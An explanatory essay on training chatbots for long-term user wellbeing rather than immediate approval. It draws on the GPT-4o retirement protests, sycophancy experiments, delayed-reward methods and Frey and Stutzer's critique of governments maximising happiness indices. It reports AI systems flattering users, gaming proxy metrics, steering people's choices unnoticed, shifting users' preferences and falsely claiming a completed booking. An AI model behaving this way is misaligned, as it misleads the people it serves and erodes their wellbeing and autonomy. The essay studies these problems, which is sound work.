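In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o. The version of GPT-4o it replaced was later than the April update, which had lasted only a few days, but by OpenAI's measure it was still nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. Many users were upset, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that they called the successors cold and robotic under the hashtag #keep4o, and that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI then announced that developers would lose access in February 2026, and the protest continued.

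Attachment to a flattering model seems to explain only some of the complaints about losing GPT-4o. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and described crying all morning. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found signs of an emotional bond in only 402 of them, or 27%. Other users complained that they had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice, that GPT-5 was less creative, or that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and put nearly 10% under users' rights and the governance of AI. The largest group, at 30%, combined experiences with GPT-4o and trust in OpenAI's response.

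These posts are good evidence that some people strongly wanted to keep the model. Thumbs ratings don't record how strongly people feel, and an average can easily hide a group that cares this much. But the researchers studied people who had joined a protest, so the posts are poor evidence of how many users felt the same way. Users who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to post under the hashtag.

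The protests over losing GPT-4o are weak evidence of whether it was good for the protesters. A lonely person might protest whether the chatbot had helped them get through the day or drawn them away from friends. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* regards the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That is a reason not to treat protest as proof of benefit, but it isn't proof of harm either, since people also protest when a library closes.

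Users may also be wrong about what they lost. As its title indicates, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* disputes the claim that the newer models had less empathy. Familiarity with the old model, a different writing style or the shock of a sudden change could make a replacement feel cold.

The protest shows that withdrawing a model can hurt people even if the replacement is better for them. Losing GPT-4o hurt people who relied on it for comfort or work, whether or not they should have relied on it. OpenAI could have reduced that harm by giving more notice and keeping both models available for a while. It could also have learned more by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups at different times and asking everyone, some weeks later, how they were sleeping, working and getting on with other people. The protesters would have had a strong case if people who had lost GPT-4o were doing worse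 than those who still had it, and OpenAI would have had one if they had been upset for a week and were then doing better.

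## Replacing momentary approval with measures of long-term wellbeing

A survey of how people were sleeping, working and getting on with others could have helped OpenAI decide what to do about GPT-4o. A company could also make the answers to such a survey its target. It would still be maximising a measurement, but one that reflects how users' lives go in the weeks after a conversation, not just how they felt when it ended.

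### Two proposals and the companies' stated aims

Anderson and colleagues argued at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 that every provider of large language models should offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. This mode would focus on outcomes that appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, progress towards a goal or more accurate beliefs. Users would opt in to it, and the ordinary mode could keep immediate approval as its target.

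In one example, a user keeps asking a chatbot what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. The chatbot can reasonably reply the first time that the other person is probably busy. If it gives the same answer for weeks, the user may put off looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of individual replies would not reveal the problem.

They also want the target to account for other people. When the woman writing to her brother rates a chatbot's advice, her rating doesn't reflect its effect on him, so they would add limits on harm to others. They would also require companies to disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update.

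Denton and colleagues at Google, writing in November 2026, call the present approach "alignment myopia", meaning that it focuses on immediate preferences and pays too little attention to later consequences. They accept that chatbots have real immediate benefits, such as making someone more confident about a difficult conversation by letting them rehearse it. But a person who hands every quarrel to a chatbot may get less practice at settling them. Denton and colleagues want developers to work out when short-term and long-term aims conflict and how to balance them, without replacing users' preferences with one fixed idea of welfare.

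Early recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for people's feeds, maximised clicks, views and likes. When researchers and platforms saw that these diverged from users' longer-term interests, many turned to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people were still using the platform. Someone with a compulsive habit scores very well on that measure, so waiting longer before measuring does little good if the company measures continued use instead of wellbeing.

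The companies' statements mix the two approaches. In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It said it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing and tells it not to flatter them or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Both are statements of intent, and neither sets out a wellbeing score for training to maximise. Denton and colleagues note that training on written principles, a method Anthropic developed, still generally involves judging single outputs rather than what happens over months.

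### Experiments that measured both liking and benefit

Replacing momentary approval with a measure of long-term wellbeing is worth the effort only if the two lead to different decisions. Several experiments have measured both how much people liked a chatbot and some sign of whether it benefited them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, according to The Decoder, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to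 repair the relationship, but more inclined to use the model again. Participants rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, according to Stanford University (2026).

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the 49% figure. Most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. The paper's own experiment compared AI and human advisers under similar conditions. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either without advice or after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of chats and human advisers did so in 47%, so the difference between people and models doesn't depend on using answers from Reddit.

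Participants much preferred the AI's advice. The effect size, *d*, was 0.92 in favour of the AI for trust in the adviser and 0.89 for the quality of the advice. This measure is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When *d* is 0.9, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group 74% of the time.

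Yet the advice made no detectable difference to what people did. They donated an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, but these differences could be due to chance in a study of 572 people, a quarter of whom were advisers. Donations don't measure the donor's wellbeing, but a company that relied on the ratings would have concluded that its AI was a far better adviser than a person, even though people made much the same decisions whichever one advised them.

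Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, reports that people enjoyed the chatbot that affirmed their views more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to a chatbot that challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more considered replies. A popular chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the affirming one. However, the learning was self-reported at the end of the chat, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone handled the relationship better afterwards.

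The gap between what people like and what benefits them also exists outside personal matters. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that sycophantic help can mislead people trying to solve a problem.

### What happened over several weeks

The most direct evidence for measuring wellbeing over a longer period comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day for three weeks, and the fourth used no chatbot. One chatbot agreed with users' views, one challenged those views, and one stayed neutral and offered several perspectives.

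After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better, more understood and more helped than those who used the neutral one. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). A company would therefore have chosen the sycophantic version if it surveyed users at the end of each chat, but the neutral one if it asked about their social lives over the three weeks.

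Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (*d* = 0.18).

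These effects are small. People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them and were no less humble about their own opinions. The researchers had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. In their further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. This seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, although blaming someone is different from being unwilling to make up with them.

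Neither liking advice nor following it shows that it improved someone's wellbeing. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) titled their study *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported doing what it had suggested. Following such advice can have serious consequences. Lee describes a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 18% had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. A company that counted such decisions as successes would be measuring its influence over people, not whether they were better off.

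Attachment is just as hard to interpret. In a trial, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. According to Akbulut and colleagues, this affected some measures of attachment. Letting the chatbot remember earlier chats led people to see it more as a friend than a tool, but it had no effect on how appealing they found it or on their social and emotional health. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. A rise in attachment scores is therefore a reason to look for harm but does not prove that harm has occurred.

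### A trial with positive results

AI can also improve scores on wellbeing scales. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks users how they feel and then suggests exercises such as journaling, walking outdoors or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week or join a waiting list, and surveyed both groups every two weeks for six weeks.

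By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those without it (*d* = 0.33). Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew. Their scores on a broad measure of flourishing stayed steady, while the other students' scores fell slightly. The app made no significant difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in their studies.

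Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflict of interest. The students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from receiving attention or wanting to please the researchers. The six main benefits were only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the app did nothing, chance would produce an average of about 0.6 significant results across 12 outcomes. Six is far more than that, but the outcomes overlap, so the six results aren't independent.

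Cachia and colleagues believe that much of the social benefit came from encouraging students to do things with other people. A company maximising minutes of chat would have little reason to include that feature. The team designed the app around existing research on wellbeing and didn't train its chatbot to maximise a wellbeing score. The trial therefore supports using wellbeing to evaluate a product, but provides no evidence about what happens when a model is trained to maximise it.

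### How a delayed outcome can enter training

The most direct method is to compare whole conversations by their results. A company contacts users two weeks later, asks whether they regret what they did, and trains the model to prefer conversations that led to less regret. Anderson and colleagues consider this the most expensive option, because somebody has to collect the outcomes over time. The results are also noisy. A user who sends a letter during a quarrel can't go back and try a different one, so the company has to compare her with other people in other quarrels.

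A cheaper method is to train another model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation that is still in progress. The company can then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Anderson and colleagues recommend a technique called potential-based shaping for this. In its simplest form:

reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

When the survey answer arrives, the company adds a final reward equal to the actual outcome minus the last prediction. The figures below are invented, and an outcome of 1 means no regret.

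| Event | Predicted chance of no regret | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The woman describes the quarrel | 0.6 | – |
| The chatbot asks what she hopes her brother will do | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| It praises her accusations | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| It offers a shorter letter | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two weeks later, she reports no regret | Outcome: 1 | +0.2 |

The rewards add up to 0.4, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting prediction of 0.6. Every later prediction cancels out because it raises one reward and lowers the next by the same amount. Even a poor predictor therefore doesn't change which conversation earns the highest total reward. If the predictor is good, the replies that helped also get higher rewards, so the model can learn from each one without a two-week wait.

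The company loses this protection if it stops sending surveys and treats the last prediction as the outcome. Suppose people in the old data had fewer regrets when the chatbot had mentioned the other person's point of view. Training might then teach the chatbot to add "your brother may see this differently" to every reply and change nothing else, much as Meta's model learned to say "bye". Predicted regret would fall even though the letters were no better.

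A short-term measure can improve while the outcome it is used to predict gets worse. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel better after a chat but reduced their satisfaction with their social lives. Even if people who feel better after a chat tend to have happier social lives, a company that used that feeling to predict social satisfaction would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

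Features of a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing are even easier to measure. Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to consider someone else's perspective, and keeps comfort separate from agreement. A grader can check these features immediately, but researchers still have to show that replies with them lead to better lives.

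A company could also ask its raters to judge long-term benefit. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Gives Advice* with people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. Across two studies with 210 participants, raters compared advice from language models with highly rated replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They preferred the models' advice, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. In the second study, human advice that an AI had polished came first overall, but polished advice from GPT-4o came first on long-term benefit. Changing the question can therefore change which response raters prefer. The raters were still only predicting long-term benefit, because nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

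A rater who has just read a response has to guess its consequences, and the response itself can distort that guess. To address this, Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) in 2025. A language model simulates what happens after the response, and the rater judges the response after seeing the result. For example, if a chatbot falsely reports that it has booked a flight, the rater would see the traveller turned away at the airport. In tests involving advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained this way served users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF.

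The method suits cases where the consequences follow from known facts, such as a failed booking. For the woman's letter, the simulator would have to predict how her brother reacts. If it overestimates how forgiving he is, raters will approve of letters that hurt him. The simulator would also need to cover months of conversations to reveal a gradual change like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

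### Credit assignment, drop-out and cost

Credit assignment means working out which of many actions caused a result. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three weeks may also start a job, catch flu and make up with a sister. Random assignment takes care of this when a company compares two whole versions of a model, because such events should be about equally common in both groups. The number of people each group needs, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

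n = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.20, like the one on social satisfaction, requires about 400 people per group, which is easy for a company with millions of users. But that effect built up over about ten conversations. If each contributed equally, the effect of one conversation would be 0.02, and detecting it would require 40,000 people per group. A single sentence in a reply has an even smaller effect, and training has to reward or penalise thousands of different replies. Delayed surveys are therefore much better suited to choosing between finished versions of a model than to teaching it what to write. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest using follow-ups first for evaluation, and later for training where researchers have validated them.

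Dropout can also bias the survey, because users who regret a chatbot's advice may be more likely to leave before they are asked about it. Suppose two versions of a chatbot have 1,000 users each. With version A, 100 users regret the advice they took, and everyone stays to answer the survey, so the measured rate is 10%. With version B, 150 regret it, but 100 of those are so annoyed that they quit before the survey. Among the 900 who remain, 50 have regrets, or 5.6%. Version B looks better only because its unhappiest users weren't counted. The company should try to survey the people who left by emailing them. If it can't, it should report that B's true rate is between 5% and 15%. That range includes A's 10%, so it doesn't show that B is better.

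The surveys also take money and time. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, plus a $4 bonus, for five sessions averaging 26 minutes and an intake survey of about the same length. That comes to about $56 each, or about $55,000 for all 992 participants, while a thumbs-up costs a company nothing. A company can survey its own users more cheaply, but it still has to wait to measure long-term effects. Meta usually ran its A/B tests for a week, so waiting another three weeks for a follow-up would make each round four times as long. Denton and colleagues observe that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after developers have finished the model and rarely influences the next one.

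Critics of long-term measurement also worry about privacy, since the company would be asking about people's marriages and moods. Anderson and colleagues accept the concern and want the company to collect as little information as possible, and only from users who opt in. That is the right way to treat people, but relying on volunteers makes the results less representative, because people who agree to answer personal questions for months are probably unusual.

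Another difficulty with making a wellbeing mode opt-in is that the people who would gain most from it may be the least likely to switch it on. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. When Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary commercial one than with a coach.

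A company might get some of the benefit by changing a model's instructions, without new training. Lee describes a test by de la Rosa and Madisetti of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with deluded users. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut replies that affirmed the delusion by 73.8%. Anderson and colleagues doubt that instructions are enough, because a model that learned to seek approval will still tend to do so. The test can't settle this because it involved no real users and didn't follow anyone over time.

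### A wellbeing score is still a proxy

Waiting to ask for feedback helps a lot when the consequences of advice appear within a few weeks. The woman's regret or relief would then reflect whether her brother replied, and flattery would lose much of its advantage.

But Goodhart's law applies to reported regret as well as to thumbs-up ratings. Suppose 100 people are thinking of writing to an estranged relative, and 60 would be glad they wrote while 40 would regret it. If a chatbot persuaded them all to wait, almost nobody would report regret two weeks later, but 60 people would miss a reconciliation. People often take longer than two weeks to regret something they didn't do. Adding a measure of progress towards the user's goals would help in this example, until the chatbot learned to raise that score too, perhaps by encouraging people to set easier goals.

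Delaying the survey also doesn't remove the chatbot's influence on the person who answers it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with an AI agent. At each step, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin toss. The specialists followed the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining any of their choices. Such people would sincerely say in a follow-up survey that they had made up their own minds, even though the agent had influenced their choices.

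Optimising for longer-term satisfaction can make this problem worse. If a company trains a chatbot to maximise users' satisfaction three months later, the chatbot could score well by changing what users want. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system could do this by converting a user named Bob to conspiracy theories.

The company also has to decide what counts as wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives as a whole, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing. These measures can give conflicting results. Flourish, for example, raised students' positive feelings without reducing their negative ones, so whether a company would consider it a success depends on which feelings it cared about. Denton and colleagues add that standards of wellbeing differ between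 cultures, and a company with a global chatbot would have to apply one standard everywhere or a different one in each place.

In a study by Benjamin and colleagues, prestige affected how medical students ranked hospitals but hardly affected how happy they expected to be there. Suppose a chatbot trained on users' later happiness advised one of these students. It would tend to recommend the friendlier hospital over the more famous one, and a survey five years later might show that students who took the advice were happier. A student who wanted the famous hospital could accept the survey's results and still think the advice was wrong for her.

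## Who controls the measure: the case against maximising aggregate happiness

The medical student's complaint doesn't depend on any fault in the survey. Frey and Stutzer raise a similar objection to governments that try to maximise total national happiness. They still think surveys measure individual welfare well enough for many purposes, and they signed guidelines calling for national indicators of wellbeing.

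### Why a valid index shouldn't become the goal

Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Surveys measure happiness reasonably well while nothing much depends on the answers.
2. If a government makes the average answer its official goal, respondents can use their answers to influence policy, and the government can gain by raising the average without making anyone happier.
3. Both will act on these incentives, so the average will stop tracking happiness.
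4. Even an accurate average would leave important questions open, because people want things besides happiness and disagree about what should count as happiness.
5. Democracies settle such questions through debate, elections and constitutional rules. A government that simply maximises the average bypasses these and uses its citizens only as sources of data.
6. Governments should therefore treat happiness research as information for public debate, and not as a quantity to maximise.

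Better surveys might fix distorted data, but they can't answer the open questions. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, and only one of them soon regains her spirits. Total happiness can't determine whether a court should award her less, because the dispute is about whether adaptation should count at all. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, add that awarding less to people who adapt quickly would encourage them to claim that they were still miserable. Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *Happiness and public choice*, also mention a single mother of several children, who may care more about her responsibilities than about her own emotional state.

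They use the phrase "metric stations" for citizens whose only role is to report their happiness. Part of their concern is that people value taking part in decisions, whatever the outcome. Stutzer's *Happiness and Public Policy* (2019) cites an experiment in which 49 Indonesian villages were randomly assigned to choose local development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The projects hardly differed, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice. A defender of maximisation can accept this result and support more direct votes, since they evidently raise satisfaction. That reply doesn't answer the objection about authority, because a government that offers votes only while they raise average satisfaction doesn't accept that citizens have a right to decide.

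Frey and Stutzer also doubt that politicians would pursue the average even if they adopted it as their goal. Their model assumes that a government tries to maximise

G(H, P, I), subject to V ≥ V′

Here H is the population's happiness, P the politicians' private benefits from holding power, and I their party's ideological goals. V is the government's vote and V′ the vote it needs for re-election. A government sure of winning can sacrifice happiness for private benefits or ideology, but one that might lose will try to win votes. Trying to win votes raises happiness only if voters reward the policies that make people happier.

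*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) cites research finding that wellbeing predicts votes for the sitting government even better than economic conditions do. If that is right, politicians who want votes often have a reason to make people happier. They would also gain less from faking the index, because miserable people can vote on how they feel, whatever the official figure is.

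### What respondents and governments would do

*Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) examines how an official happiness goal would change behaviour, starting with the people who answer the survey. A left-wing person living under a right-wing government has a reason to say she is less happy than she is, because a low score makes the government look bad. *Happiness And Public Policies* (Frey, 2012) adds that a supporter of the government has a reason to overstate her happiness. Frey thinks national income suffers less from this problem, because buying unwanted things to mislead statisticians would waste money, while misstating her happiness would at most trouble a respondent's conscience.

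*Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) points out that nobody can know in advance which way the index would be wrong, because that depends on the size of each group and how much its members exaggerate. The error could also change suddenly. Suppose that, for political reasons, the 10% of respondents who are left-wing lower their answers by three points out of ten under a right-wing government, while the 6% who are right-wing raise theirs by the same amount. The average is then 0.12 points too low. If the left wins an election, both groups switch and the average becomes 0.12 points too high, so the index rises by 0.24 although nobody's life has changed. Frijters and colleagues put the effect of losing a job in Britain at −0.46 points, so if another 5% of people became unemployed, their own loss would lower the national average by only about 0.02.

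It is less clear that many people would bother to misreport. In a survey of 2,000 people, one person who understates her happiness by three points lowers the average by only 0.0015. Lying takes almost no effort, though, so some people might still do it as a protest. The temptation would be greater if the answers brought in money for a small group. Frey and Stutzer imagine a government that sends extra funds to regions where people report low satisfaction, which would give everyone in a region a shared reason to understate their satisfaction.

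Governments have much more to gain than any single respondent. Frey and Gallus divide governments' likely responses into desirable, dubious and illegitimate ones. The desirable ones improve people's lives, for example by reducing unemployment, controlling inflation, improving schools and ending subsidies for commuting, which tends to make people unhappy. A government can also fairly point out that a foreign recession or natural disaster has lowered the score, though Frey and Gallus note that governments often use such events to excuse their own failures.

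The dubious responses mostly raise the score without improving anything:

- **Propaganda.** The government tries to persuade people that conditions are good, or blames a poor result on its predecessor.
- **Question order and dates.** It asks about happiness before politics, or runs the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day.
- **Who is counted.** It leaves out immigrants, prisoners and mentally ill people, and includes visitors.
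- **Missing and extreme answers.** It sends reminders to people who are probably content but not to those in areas of high unemployment, then discards the lowest scores as frivolous.
- **A new index.** It replaces the old measure with a more favourable one and calls it an improvement.

The order of questions can have a large effect on scores, as Gallup's political questions showed. Choosing a favourable survey date might do little to raise an index of life satisfaction, since ladder scores hardly changed over the week. Leaving people out has a moderate effect. If the national average is 7.5 and the government excludes a group that makes up 5% of the population and averages 5, the published figure rises to about 7.6.

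Frey and Gallus also list a pill that makes people happier, which they consider less outlandish than it sounds because many people already use alcohol, coffee or drugs to improve their mood. Unlike the statistical tricks, the pill really would make people feel better, so a rise in the index would be accurate. Frey and Stutzer use the pill to make a different point, which also applies if a government lowers people's material aspirations so that they appreciate later gains more. A happiness total would count both policies as successes, but people still have to decide whether a government may change them in these ways.

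The illegitimate response is fraud, in which the government deletes unhappy people's answers and invents happy ones. Frey and Gallus think this would be hard or even impossible to detect, since nobody can check a happiness score against an observable fact.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Frey and Stutzer connect these distortions to Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique, published by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976. Goodhart's law applies here because survey answers stop reflecting happiness when people misreport or officials tamper with the survey. Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so an economic model based on data from one policy may give wrong predictions once the government adopts another.

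Frey and Stutzer give the example of the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might accept more inflation to reduce unemployment, but once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs may disappear.

A happiness policy could fail because of the problem the Lucas critique describes, even if everyone answered honestly. Stutzer expects this problem to matter most for policies that give people money, services or attention, because people can change their behaviour to qualify. He also warns about side effects that are easy to miss in survey data. Stigma is part of why unemployed people are unhappy, but it may also push them to look for work, so reducing it to make them happier could make a generous benefit system unaffordable. Similarly, stronger job protection reassures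 people who have jobs but can make employers reluctant to hire.

### Evidence that governments would manipulate the index

Frey and Gallus admit that there is "only scant literature" on how far governments manipulate data. Their examples all come from statistics other than happiness. Argentina's official inflation rate was 9.7% when the true rate was reportedly close to 24%, and the European Commission found deliberate misreporting in Greece's deficit figures. Frey and Stutzer describe a subtler case from Britain in the 1980s. The government switched from counting everyone registered as unemployed to counting only those claiming benefits, so each new restriction on benefits automatically lowered the official figure. They quote a 1994 study by Gregg, which found that all but one of the changes had reduced the figure.

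These cases are good evidence that even democratic governments manipulate politically important figures. They are weaker evidence about happiness surveys, because few governments have staked their re-election on one. Frey and Gallus make the plausible but largely untested prediction that a happiness index would be manipulated more than economic statistics, both because it would attract so much attention as the sole goal and because subjective answers are easier to alter.

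On the other hand, Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that happiness surveys are cheap enough for outsiders to repeat one that looks rigged. Gallup already asks people in more than 130 countries about their lives. If a government's index rose by a full point while Gallup's figure stayed flat, people would notice. Smaller distortions would be harder to catch. In a poll of 1,000 people whose answers have a standard deviation of two points, the average has a margin of error of about 0.12, roughly what the government in the earlier example gained by dropping 5% of the population.

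### Layard's case for happiness as the goal

The British economist Richard Layard is the best-known defender of happiness as the goal of policy. In his book *Happiness* (2005), he argues that principles such as freedom give little guidance on many public choices, for example how to treat criminals or reduce traffic, and that only the aim of maximising human happiness can settle them. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) argues more generally that a government with several objectives needs an overall criterion to decide how much each matters, and that the population's wellbeing is the most reasonable candidate. This is a serious point, because a government that refuses to name a criterion still has to choose between a hospital and a road, and may end up favouring whoever lobbies hardest.

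Frijters and colleagues, who include Layard, explain how a government could apply the criterion. Elected politicians would still set the total budget. Officials would then estimate how much happiness each policy adds per pound and fund the policies in order, starting with the highest, until the money ran out. New proposals would be judged against the happiness per pound of the last policy funded. Frijters and colleagues would publish a list of the best current estimates, such as that for the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction, which anyone could challenge with better evidence.

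They expect priorities to change considerably. In British data, all the factors they considered explained only 19% of the variation in life satisfaction among adults. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounted for 46% of that explained variation, compared with 10% for income. Another advantage, which Frey and Stutzer grant, is that a happiness total counts everyone equally, while national income largely ignores the preferences of people who have no money to spend.

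Frijters and colleagues accept that people can lie about their satisfaction and that survey designers can easily manipulate the answers, but argue that an imperfect measure can still be useful. The quality-adjusted life year, which combines the length of a person's life with its quality, was fairly crude when health officials adopted it, and they improved it over decades in response to criticism.

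Stutzer agrees that comparing policies by happiness per pound can be a practical aid to decisions, but he doesn't think it should determine them. The result can depend heavily on which estimate is used. He gives the example of a 1972 reform that kept British pupils in school for an extra year. One study found that the reform raised their later life satisfaction, and another found that it lowered it. The list that Frijters and colleagues propose uses the negative result. Someone who chose the positive result could make the same policy look good without changing any survey answers. Publishing the list at least lets critics see the choice and dispute it.

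### How Britain uses wellbeing measures

Britain has adopted part of this programme. Since 2011, its Office for National Statistics has asked people about life satisfaction, happiness, anxiety and whether what they do feels worthwhile. *The Green Book (2026)*, which UK government departments must follow when they propose significant spending, lets officials count effects on wellbeing as benefits. The unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

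Suppose a counselling programme costs £3.5 million and raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for a year. That is 300 WELLBYs, worth £3.9 million at the recommended value but £3 million at the low value, which is less than the programme costs. The choice of price can therefore determine whether the benefits exceed the cost, even if nobody manipulates the survey.

But the government doesn't tell officials to maximise WELLBYs. Its guidance warns that no single summary figure is enough for a decision, and asks officials to consider risks, effects they can't put a price on, and who gains and loses. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament in June 2026 that the latest update reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing. The government's approach is closer to Frey and Stutzer's recommendation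 than to Layard's, because it treats wellbeing as one consideration among several.

This way of using surveys also gives people little reason to lie. Officials look for statistical links in past surveys between people's circumstances and their life satisfaction, instead of asking people how much a proposed park would improve their lives. A respondent therefore can't know which future project her answer might affect.

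### Independent offices and rival indices

A government could also hand the survey to an independent body. Frey and Stutzer suggest one modelled on an independent central bank, with in-depth interviews and surveys that aren't tied to particular policies. They say the effectiveness of such safeguards "remains to be tested". Frey himself is more sceptical, because he doubts that many central banks are truly independent and thinks academics may hesitate to expose manipulation if they want government grants or advisory posts.

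He would prefer several competing indices, published by groups such as trade unions and environmental organisations, each of which would have to explain why its measure captured something important. Frey and Gallus add that a government would struggle to manipulate many indicators at once. But every party could then quote whichever index suited it, and Frey and Stutzer themselves worry that a stream of new measures would confuse voters. An independent office with fixed questions and open data, checked by a few outside surveys, seems a better safeguard than either the office or the surveys alone.

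Independence protects the figures from the government but not from respondents who answer strategically. It also doesn't answer the complaint about metric stations, because even if nobody could manipulate the happiness index, citizens could still have no say in whether their government should maximise it.

### Comparing a government with an AI company

These papers are about governments, and Frey and his co-authors don't extend their arguments to AI companies. The analogy is natural because a company that wants satisfied users faces many of the same temptations. The company's actions in the table are hypothetical.

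| Response | What a government might do | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | Reduce unemployment | Make answers more accurate |
| Dubious | Put the happiness question before the political ones | Ask for a rating after a finished task, not after a failed one |
| Dubious | Leave prisoners out of the survey | Leave out people who have closed their accounts |
| Dubious | Adopt a more favourable index | Publish the rate of hearts when thumbs ratings fall |
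| Dubious | Hand out a happiness pill | Train the chatbot to flatter |
| Illegitimate | Invent happy respondents | Invent or delete ratings |

The analogy holds best for control over the measure. In a democracy, a government has to deal with opposition parties, a free press and sometimes an independent statistics office. An AI company can design the chatbot, write the survey question, decide who sees it, keep the raw answers and choose which results to publish. Outsiders can run their own surveys, but they usually can't see the company's logs.

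The company's problem is worse in one respect, because it can arise without anyone intending it. Somebody in government has to think of moving a survey to Valentine's Day, but training on ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter people even if everyone at the company wants it to be honest.

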